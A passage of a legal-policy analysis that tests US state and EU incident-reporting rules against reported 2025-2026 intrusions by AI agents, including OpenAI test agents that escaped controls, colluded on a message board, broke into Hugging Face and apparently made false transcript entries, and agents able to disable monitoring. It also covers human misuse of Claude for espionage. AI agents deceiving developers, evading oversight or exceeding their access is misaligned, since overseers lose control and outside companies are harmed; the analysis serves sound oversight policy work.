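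Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Hugging Face intrusion put lives at imminent risk. However, KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies.

### What a report would have told California

A report to Cal OES would have contained much less than OpenAI later published. SB 53 requires the state's form to cover only four things: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may send an amended report but doesn't have to. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful to the state than anything SB 53 would have produced.

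Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model deceived it and whether the deception shows a greater risk. Yet incident reports are meant to alert the state that something needs investigating. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned about the false entries only because OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine its transcripts.

Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so Hugging Face or the outside investigators could have filed a report. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

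Outsiders may never learn exactly what the state received, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report can include only anonymised and aggregated information. If Cal OES has received only one or two incident reports, it may not be able to say much about them without identifying the company.

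### A similar event in New York in 2027

If agents attacked another company in the same way in 2027, New York's definition would raise the same problems as California's. The agents would still have to deceive their developer, and the deception would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York requires a developer to report with less certainty than California does. In California, a developer that is still unsure whether its model deceived it can argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident. In New York, it has to report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A developer that found false entries in its transcripts might have to report within three days, before it knew how many there were or why the agents had made them. It would still need reasonable grounds to believe that every part of the definition was met, including the increase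 in risk.

New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify the answer through regulations. For instance, it could say that misleading an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer, or explain what a developer should compare when deciding whether risk has increased. It probably couldn't drop the deception requirement, because a regulation has to stay within the statute.

DWT says New York's fines start at $1 million for a first violation and reach $3 million for later ones, whereas California's maximum stays at $1 million per violation.

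New York's law might cover less in one respect, because it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. A developer that built and ran such a model entirely outside New York could argue that the law didn't apply. The state might answer that the model was operating in New York once its agents ran commands on a victim's servers there. That argument would depend on where the servers were, which a developer might not know within 72 hours.

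## How the EU code would classify the same intrusions

OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face intrusion, but it did tell the European Commission, apparently before it told the public. Most of the disclosed intrusions are clearly relevant to what EU law calls systemic risk. It is harder to say which were serious incidents that the developer had to report, because the AI Act and the code list different events, and the act may not cover a model that its developer never released.

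### Systemic risk without a casualty threshold

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the reporting duty and applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer to the companies that build on its model and their customers.

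The word "significant" sets a minimum, but the definition specifies no number of casualties or sum of money. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the act's definitions, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A fairly likely, moderate harm can therefore matter as much as an unlikely disaster, which is not the case under SB 53.

Developers that signed the code have less room to argue about the definition. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with systemic risk, an appendix lists four risks that signatories must treat as systemic for each of their models. Two of them bear on the intrusions:

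- **Cyber offence** covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, for example through "attack scaling".
- **Loss of control** covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The code's cyber-offence entry includes help for human attackers, so an intrusion can show the same systemic risk whether a gang approves every command or leaves its agent unattended. Elsewhere, the code lists autonomy as one of many things that can make a risk worse. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act similarly lists autonomy alongside misuse and access to tools.

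GTG-1002 fits "attack scaling" best. Claude probably didn't lower the barriers to entry much, because a state-sponsored group can already hack, but it let the operators attack roughly 30 organisations while they spent minutes reviewing work that took the model hours. There is better evidence of lower barriers in GTG-2002, which was run by a single criminal, and GTG-50029, in which a lone hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations.

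The main objection to counting GTG-1002 under the code's cyber-offence entry is that its attacks used ordinary techniques and mostly failed. A company that hadn't signed the code could also argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models if an older one could have run the same tools. These are fair points about the campaign's success, but running many intrusions at once took a good deal of coordination, and the entry covers what a model could enable as well as what it has done.

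The code already requires signatories to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk, so for them GTG-1002 is evidence of how likely and how severe the harm might be. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Each signatory writes its own criteria for that judgment, so the same campaign could lead one to judge a risk unacceptable and another to accept it.

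The Hugging Face intrusion is relevant to both entries. OpenAI could not reliably direct or stop its agents during the attack because it didn't know the attack was happening. The code also lists "colluding" with other models and the ability to evade human oversight as sources of risk, and the agents showed both. Under the code, loss of control counts as a systemic risk even if nobody is injured, whereas California's incident category of the same name requires death or bodily injury.

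### Deadlines for a serious incident

Measure 9.3 of the code sets the deadlines for a signatory's first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The table compares the measure's categories with the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Also in Article 3(49)? |
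|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days | No |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, so a report isn't late just because the attack went unnoticed for three months. The signatory must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the result, directly or indirectly, even if it has no proof.

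A first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and what the developer has done or recommends that the authorities do. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. This is far more than the short statement California requires.

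The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It has also said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. That gives a developer some reason to report when it isn't sure it has to.

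### Does a cyberattack count by itself?

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that results, directly or indirectly, in one of the listed harms. A cybersecurity breach isn't on the list. Under the code's glossary, the act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation when the code uses a term defined in Article 3.

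On a narrow reading, therefore, a cyberattack is a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the harms in the act. The code's five-day category would still have a purpose, because a report on a cyberattack that seriously harmed property would be due within five days instead of 15. But the narrow reading fits poorly with one of the category's own examples, a model copying its weights to an outside server. That might not damage infrastructure or anyone's health or rights, and the developer would still have its own copy, yet the code is presumably meant to require a report of it.

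On a broad reading of the code, a serious breach is enough to require a report. Signatories promised to report breaches when they accepted Measure 9.3, and a voluntary code can require more than the law does. The code's interpretation clause also favours the reading that best serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. But signatories committed to reporting "serious incidents", and the glossary refers to the act for the definition of that term.

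The narrow reading is stronger as an account of the legal duty, since a voluntary code can't add an item to a list in a regulation. It is less safe for signatories to follow, because a company that relies on the code to prove its compliance would have trouble explaining why it ignored a category the code lists by name.

The definition is also awkward because it refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. This probably makes no difference to the disclosed intrusions, because Claude Code and OpenAI's test agents were models connected to tools, and so were systems. Taken literally, though, the definition would exclude any incident that happened before someone had built the model into a system, which would leave a gap in the reporting duty for stolen weights.

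Official guidance doesn't resolve the conflict. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies with both duties may use the draft as a reference point, which is reasonable because Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" for both. The November form sets out what to put in a report, but it can't change the definition in the act.

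### GTG-1002 under both readings

On the broad reading, GTG-1002's campaign was a serious incident. The group broke into major technology companies and government agencies, which any reasonable definition of "serious cybersecurity breach" would seem to cover. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, so a first report would have been due around 20 September. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, but that doesn't show whether it had reported to the AI Office privately.

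The fact that people directed the campaign doesn't rule it out on either reading. The code covers indirect involvement, and its examples of monitoring include collecting information about users who break a model's rules and the incidents that follow. Article 3(49) is slightly less clear, because Claude didn't malfunction when it did what its users wanted. But the definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", and "incident" would add nothing if it meant only a malfunction.

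Under the narrow reading, the intrusions qualify only if they caused one of the listed harms. Anthropic reports no death, injury or disruption of infrastructure, so they would have to qualify through harm to property or fundamental rights.

"Serious harm to property" has no billion-dollar threshold, which strengthens the case that stealing a valuable secret would qualify. But European law gives less support than American law for treating a secret as property. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive states that it doesn't create an exclusive right to secret information. A company could still cite the cost of rebuilding its systems after a theft, but Anthropic reports no such costs.

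The argument from fundamental rights depends on personal data, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns that protection into detailed obligations. Attackers who steal personal data may infringe the GDPR by using it unlawfully, although it is uncertain whether the regulation applies to a foreign intelligence service. The hacked organization may also have infringed it through poor security. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority, that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate.

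Under the draft guidance on high-risk systems, interference with Charter rights must also be significant and on a large scale to count, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that GTG-1002 stole personal records on that scale. Given the known facts, the GTG-1002 intrusions probably weren't a serious incident under the narrow reading.

GTG-50029 is a much stronger case, because the GDPR gives political opinions special protection. The hacktivist exposed people's political affiliations, and one theft took about 140,000 records, which is large-scale by most standards. The campaign probably meets even the narrow definition, although it involved only one attacker and falls far short of SB 53's thresholds.

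It is not known whether any of GTG-1002's victims were in the EU. That may not matter much, because the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and Article 3(49) contains no requirement about where the harm happens. Location matters more for the argument from fundamental rights, which requires an obligation under EU law. An attack on a purely American company's American customers would usually not involve such an obligation.

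### Older models and companies that did not sign

A separate problem is that GTG-1002 may have used a version of Claude released before 2 August 2025, and models released before that date have a transition period that lasts until August 2027. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, three days after the cut-off.

Even Opus 4.1 might not count as a new model. Under the code's glossary, versions of a model that its developer has fine-tuned for different purposes count as the same model. If Opus 4.1 was only an improved version of Opus 4, Anthropic could argue that it had until 2027 to comply for Opus 4.1 too. So Anthropic may have had no legal duty to report the campaign in 2025, even if it was a serious incident. Anthropic had signed the code, but that doesn't obviously change this, because the code is a way to meet duties under the act and doesn't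 make them start earlier.

Whether the company has signed the code matters more for newer models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta said it would not. Google and Meta have both had cases in security tests run with the firm Irregular. If a model in each case had got into an outside company's network but done no lasting damage, Google would have to address the code's five-day reporting category, while Meta could argue from Article 3(49) alone that it had nothing to report.

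Meta's position would have its own risks. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "alternative adequate means of compliance" from companies that have not signed the code, and the Commission may well use the code as its standard for judging them. A company with no process for reporting cyberattacks would have to persuade the Commission that its own approach was just as good.

### Hugging Face and the unreleased model

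On the broad reading, the Hugging Face intrusion would clearly count, because agents gained administrator-level access to another company's servers. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by 25 July.

Under the narrow reading, the Hugging Face intrusion is more likely to qualify than GTG-1002, because the company had to rebuild its compromised servers, which looks like harm to property. It is hard to say whether that harm was serious without knowing the cost. The personal-data argument is weak because the agents seem to have reached little customer data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

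Lawyers have argued more about whether the AI Act applied at all. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the German technology site Hardwareluxx's account of Euronews reporting, the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that it covers these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

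The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the official much. The act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data about the system, and OpenAI wasn't trying anything out on Hugging Face. A better argument is that the exemption covers testing activity, and breaking into another company isn't testing, even if it began during a test. Article 55 also supports the official, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use.

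However, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. If a developer never sells a model, that exclusion could apply indefinitely. A company could then avoid the EU rules by keeping its most dangerous model to itself. That would be an odd result, but it may just show that the legislators had commercial products in mind. SB 53 avoids the problem by explicitly covering internal use.

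The research exemption may not matter, for two reasons. About 35 of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If that model was already on the EU market in July, an exemption for work before release can't cover it, and the code requires a report even when a model's involvement was indirect. The code's definition of a single model is also broad. If OpenAI built the research model by further training one it already sold, the Commission could treat the two as versions of the same model.

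The models in Anthropic's three test incidents included Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial product, and a model used purely for research. On the broad reading, a break-in at a real company probably counts if the breach was serious, even if the model thought it was part of an exercise. The narrow reading requires harm of a kind the act lists, and Anthropic's disclosures record none.

The classifications in the table hold only if the AI Act applies to each model, which is uncertain for the model used in the GTG-1002 intrusions and for most of the models in the tests.

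| Case | Systemic risk it bears on | Serious incident if a breach is enough? | Serious incident under Article 3(49) alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Cyber offence | Yes | Probably not, on the known facts |
| GTG-2002 | Cyber offence | Yes | Arguable, because of the health records |
| GTG-50014 | Cyber offence | Yes | Arguable, because of the amount of personal data |
| GTG-50029 | Cyber offence | Yes | Probably |
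| Hugging Face | Loss of control and cyber offence | Yes | Arguable, because of the rebuilt servers |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | Mainly cyber offence | Probably | Probably not |

### Near misses

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. California and New York have no equivalent category. On the narrow reading of "serious incident", much of what developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including GTG-1002 and perhaps the Hugging Face intrusion, would be near misses.

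A near miss doesn't have to be reported by itself, but signatories have to use the information in four ways:

- They take it into account when they identify the systemic risks of a model.
- They reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.
- They update a model's safety report if a near miss materially undermines their reasons for calling its risks acceptable.
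- They include any pattern of connected near misses when they report a serious incident.

The third duty can indirectly alert the AI Office to a near miss, because a signatory must send the office an updated safety report within five business days of approving it. But the signatory only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". So whether the AI Office learns of a cyberattack within days or perhaps months later depends partly on which of the two readings applies.

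A near miss involving "a similar model" can also trigger an update, and the code doesn't limit that term to the company's own models. After July 2026, a signatory running comparable hacking tests could hardly claim that the events at OpenAI were irrelevant to its own risks. Under the same rule, an incident with OpenAI's research model could require an update to the safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the research model has no report of its own.

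Responders dealt with the agents' compromise of one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 and 5 July. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face. If it was only a near miss, OpenAI had to consider what it meant for its risk assessments but had no reporting deadline. A near miss seems more likely, because the service was OpenAI's own and the company quickly took it offline. There is no reason to think a report would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since the AI Office would have had only a day to read it.

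### What the Commission has done

On 31 July 2026, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, so it informed the Commission well within the code's five-day deadline. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, which gave it until 29 July to report them. It published on 30 July, so the officials' account doesn't show whether it met the deadline. The account also doesn't show whether either company's briefing contained everything that a formal first report should.

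The Commission's power to enforce these rules began two days later, on 2 August. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of that set, but Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A separate set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

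In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a different case. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four researchers traced 14,666 edits on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents used the wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met a deadline.

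Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's blog, suggests that OpenAI may not have had to file the report. On the narrow reading he is probably right, because filling a wiki with unwanted pages is a nuisance but hardly serious harm to property. On the broad reading, the answer depends on whether the attempts to exploit the site amounted to a serious breach. OpenAI's decision to file doesn't show that it had to, since a cautious company might report a doubtful case.

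OpenAI did not file a report in every case. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the EU rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. Until that is settled, the missing report doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law.

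By mid-October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) also reported, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers were contesting the act's reach. Hardwareluxx added that the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and wanted details about safety, external evaluations and the monitoring of how people use the models. These subjects closely match those of the August safety requests, so the October reports may describe the same requests rather than a new round.

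If the Commission found a violation, it could fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The figures of 7 percent and €35 million often cited in the press apply to prohibited uses of AI. The Commission would struggle to fine a company for a report that was only a few days late in July, before its power to impose fines began. When Hardwareluxx published its account in October, the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

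## Repealed and proposed wordings applied to the same intrusions

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a reporting duty that would probably have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The state repealed it in March 2026, a month before the earliest agent-initiated intrusion that Anthropic later found. Since then, OpenAI, legal researchers and SB 53's author have argued that the California law should be broader.

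### The "safety incident" in the 2025 RAISE Act

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) told large developers to report every "safety incident". The term covered any known case of "critical harm". It also covered four other kinds of event, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
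- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls";
- "unauthorized use of a frontier model".

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages "to rights in money or property". The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a crime with "no meaningful human intervention". The text had no separate item for evading control, but it didn't require all the harm to come from a single incident.

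The 2025 text set a casualty threshold about twice as high as SB 53's, but its reporting duty was much broader. An event could be reportable even if nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone, as long as it showed that the risk had increased.

### Hugging Face and GTG-1002 under the repealed text

The Hugging Face intrusion fits two of the four kinds of event. The agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

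The harder requirement is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It resembles the requirement that probably keeps the intrusion out of California's deception category, but the 2025 text didn't say "materially" and covered the whole incident, so the escape, the coordination between agents and the speed of the break-in would all count. The intrusion probably showed that the risk had increased. A developer could object that copying code is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage, but the text required only an increase in risk.

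The reporting deadline was 72 hours, much as in the current act, but the broader definition of a safety incident might have covered an earlier event, the compromise of OpenAI's internal service on 4 and 5 July 2026. If so, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 8 July, three days before agents got into Hugging Face.

New York probably could not have prevented the attack in three days, because the report needed only a date, a reason and "a short and plain statement". The duty to report might have helped more inside OpenAI, whose leaders had missed the significance of the agents' message board. A legal deadline would have given someone there a reason to put the facts together.

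GTG-1002 is harder to decide. Claude did what its users asked, so the first kind of event doesn't apply. The second includes "malicious use", but that most naturally means malicious use of the weights, which the group never had. The operators got around Anthropic's safeguards by lying, though it is debatable whether that was a "critical failure" of the safeguards.

That leaves "unauthorized use". Anthropic forbids hacking with its models, so in one sense the use was plainly unauthorised. Read more narrowly, the phrase would cover only use by someone with no right to use the model at all, such as a person with a stolen account. The US Supreme Court read a similar phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people don't exceed their authorised access to a computer merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But the court was worried about turning ordinary rule-breaking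 into a federal crime, and that concern doesn't apply to a duty to send the state a short report.

The campaign would also have to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2025 text mentions human intervention but no other human involvement, so an attack could still meet the definition if an operator watched without stepping in. GTG-1002's operators did more than watch, because they approved the break-ins. But the campaign only had to indicate a risk, and an attacker who removed the approval step would have had an almost fully autonomous operation. GTG-50020 later built a system that apparently worked that way. This wording therefore arguably required a report on GTG-1002, whereas the current wording clearly doesn't.

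An even earlier version, published by the New York State Senate, would have fitted GTG-1002 better. Its definition of critical harm included crimes that a model commits with "limited human intervention", and four to six human decisions in a campaign is a good example of that. The legislature changed the phrase to "no meaningful human intervention" before it passed the bill, and California's legislature made a very similar change to SB 53 that September.

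### What replaced it, and the copy in Illinois

The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and postponed the act's start from that month to January 2027. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and that legislators then won back some stronger measures. The final act kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's definition of an incident. It also dropped the 2025 ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

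Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also repeats California's four categories of critical safety incident and its definition of catastrophic risk, so none of the disclosed intrusions would be classified differently there. Its procedure differs from California's in that developers have 72 hours to report and must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

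Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first in the United States. The auditors check whether a developer follows its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. They could criticise a company for never reading its logs, but not for failing to report an intrusion that the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out.

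### What New York could add by regulation

New York may be able to widen its reporting rules without a new statute. Section 1429 of the amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A regulation can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, but section 1429 might let the office require a separate, shorter notice of less serious events.

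A developer would reply that "consider" doesn't mean "adopt", but that argument is weak because there would be little point in letting an office consider rules it could never make. A better argument is that the section's main example is information about an incident that already qualifies, although the section says its examples aren't a complete list.

The office doesn't appear to have proposed any such rule by December 2026. It has opened a registration portal and issued guidance on when large developers must send their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A kill switch wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI didn't know there was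 an intrusion to stop.

### OpenAI's amendment

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's post. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that bypass a developer's internal security.

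The Hugging Face intrusion fits the first part almost exactly, because agents taking a test got past another company's security and copied private code and credentials. To apply it, a company wouldn't have to find deception, count casualties or work out how much the risk had increased. Anthropic's three test incidents probably fit as well, since a model that gets into a real organisation's systems could usually reach something confidential.

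GTG-1002 falls outside the proposal because Claude was a released product and the danger came from its users, and all the other human-directed campaigns fall outside it for the same reason. An agent doing ordinary work inside the company that built it might also fall outside, because the model would be neither in training nor under evaluation. This possible gap matters because the agents in OpenAI's October disclosure could disable monitoring, and OpenAI was using them internally.

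Another limit of the wording is that it would require monitoring but not reporting. If California added only a duty to monitor, OpenAI could watch its agents break into another company, stop them and still have no duty to report the intrusion to Cal OES, because the definition of a critical safety incident would be unchanged.

Monitoring would still address what went wrong in July, when OpenAI wasn't checking the agents' reasoning. A reporting duty alone can't, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

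Such rules would cost money, however. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that they "require meaningful compute". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Governor Newsom a year earlier, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often couldn't.

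The seriousness of this objection depends on whom the duty would cover. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, and California could do the same with monitoring. A start-up would then avoid the cost, but it would have no duty to monitor its agents even if they were just as capable of breaking into another company.

The Next Web noted that OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature doesn't appear to have acted on it. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a simpler law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

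### Wiener, Carnegie and a test based on surprise

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener regards the narrower law as a mistake and says Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047.

On incident reporting, Wiener has a good case. SB 1047 listed almost the same four kinds of event as New York's 2025 text, which seems to have borrowed them, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It would have been less likely to cover GTG-1002, because it counted unauthorised use only if the use caused or materially enabled critical harm. But SB 1047 also imposed duties unrelated to reporting, such as being able to shut a model down completely. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that SB 53's reporting duty is narrow, and California could widen that duty without reviving the rest of the vetoed bill.

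In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. A wider reporting duty suits that problem because asking for too many reports does less harm than requiring the wrong safeguard. Their summary doesn't propose a new definition, though, and Cal OES couldn't adopt one by itself. Co-author Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, so their work may at least influence how the office handles incident reports.

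Arnold and Llerena propose the broadest test, in which reporting would depend on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Good candidates for reporting would be events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security.

This is the only proposal that clearly covers both main cases. The Hugging Face intrusion meets all three descriptions. GTG-1002 was unexpected in September 2025 and showed what agents could do in a real espionage campaign. A similar campaign a year later might not require a report, because Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to matter less once people understand them. The weakness is that a company can't easily predict what would surprise a regulator, so Arnold and Llerena also want an agency empowered to specify the details.

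The table applies each wording to four events. It assumes that each model was large enough to be covered and, for OpenAI's proposal, that developers would have to report what their monitoring found.

| Wording | Hugging Face | Compromise of OpenAI's internal service, early July 2026 | Anthropic's three test incidents | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current definition in California, New York and Illinois | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No, on the known losses |
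| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | No; the service was OpenAI's own | Probably | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's test | Yes | Probably, as a security failure | Yes | Yes |

Deleting "under training or evaluation" from OpenAI's wording would make it cover GTG-1002, but also every case in which a criminal uses a released model to break into a company. The number of those cases is one of the main reasons for keeping the definition narrow.

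### Would a broader rule produce too many reports?

If each of the 832 bans in Anthropic's year-long study of malicious cyber activity had required its own report, the company would have filed about 16 a week, and other developers would have added theirs. New York's office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, so an important report could easily be overlooked. Something similar happened inside OpenAI with the June alert about the agents' message board. A narrow rule makes reports rare, so an official who receives one knows it is serious.

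This is a good argument against reporting every misuse, but none of the broader wordings requires that. The 2025 RAISE Act required evidence of increased risk, which most of the 832 accounts probably wouldn't have provided. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so hundreds of routine bans could fit into one quarterly summary.

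The current rule may be too narrow. California's duty to report incidents has applied since January 2026, and there is no public sign that any developer has filed a report. Confidentiality rules could be hiding some reports, but the public doesn't seem to have learned about any of the intrusions through the law.

### Is a narrow rule clearer?

A company that faces a penalty should be able to tell what the law requires. The 2025 RAISE Act didn't define "critical failure", "unauthorized use" or "demonstrable evidence", yet it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. With 72 hours to decide, a careful company would report almost everything, and its engineers might spend the first days of an emergency helping lawyers draft reports. Hochul's complaint that the bill wasn't specific enough was fair, and a threshold based on deaths and dollars is much easier to apply.

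The deception category, the part of the current law that matters most for these intrusions, has no numerical thresholds. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about each of its requirements, even after weeks of investigation. OpenAI's wording is broader in some ways but also clearer, because engineers can usually establish whether an agent got past another company's security. Legal certainty is therefore a reason to choose plain wording, which can still be broad.

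### Do other laws already cover it?

Computer-crime laws already punish people like GTG-1002's operators, and breach-notification laws require many victims to tell their customers. Supporters of a narrow rule can reasonably ask what another report would add, especially now that the EU's code calls for its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

Computer-crime and breach-notification laws leave a gap when the attacker is an AI agent. Computer-crime laws punish people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Breach-notification laws require the victim to report the breach, usually only if it involves personal data. California's law applies when someone acquires residents' unencrypted personal information, which may not have happened at Hugging Face.

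A victim also has to know about the intrusion. Two of the victims of Anthropic's tests didn't, and Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. Often only the developer can connect an intrusion to a particular model, and in these three states it usually has no duty to tell anyone.

Companies that have signed the EU code already need staff and procedures for reporting breaches, so a similar American duty would cost them less. But the EU duty doesn't give California or New York officials information about those breaches.

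### Is voluntary disclosure enough?

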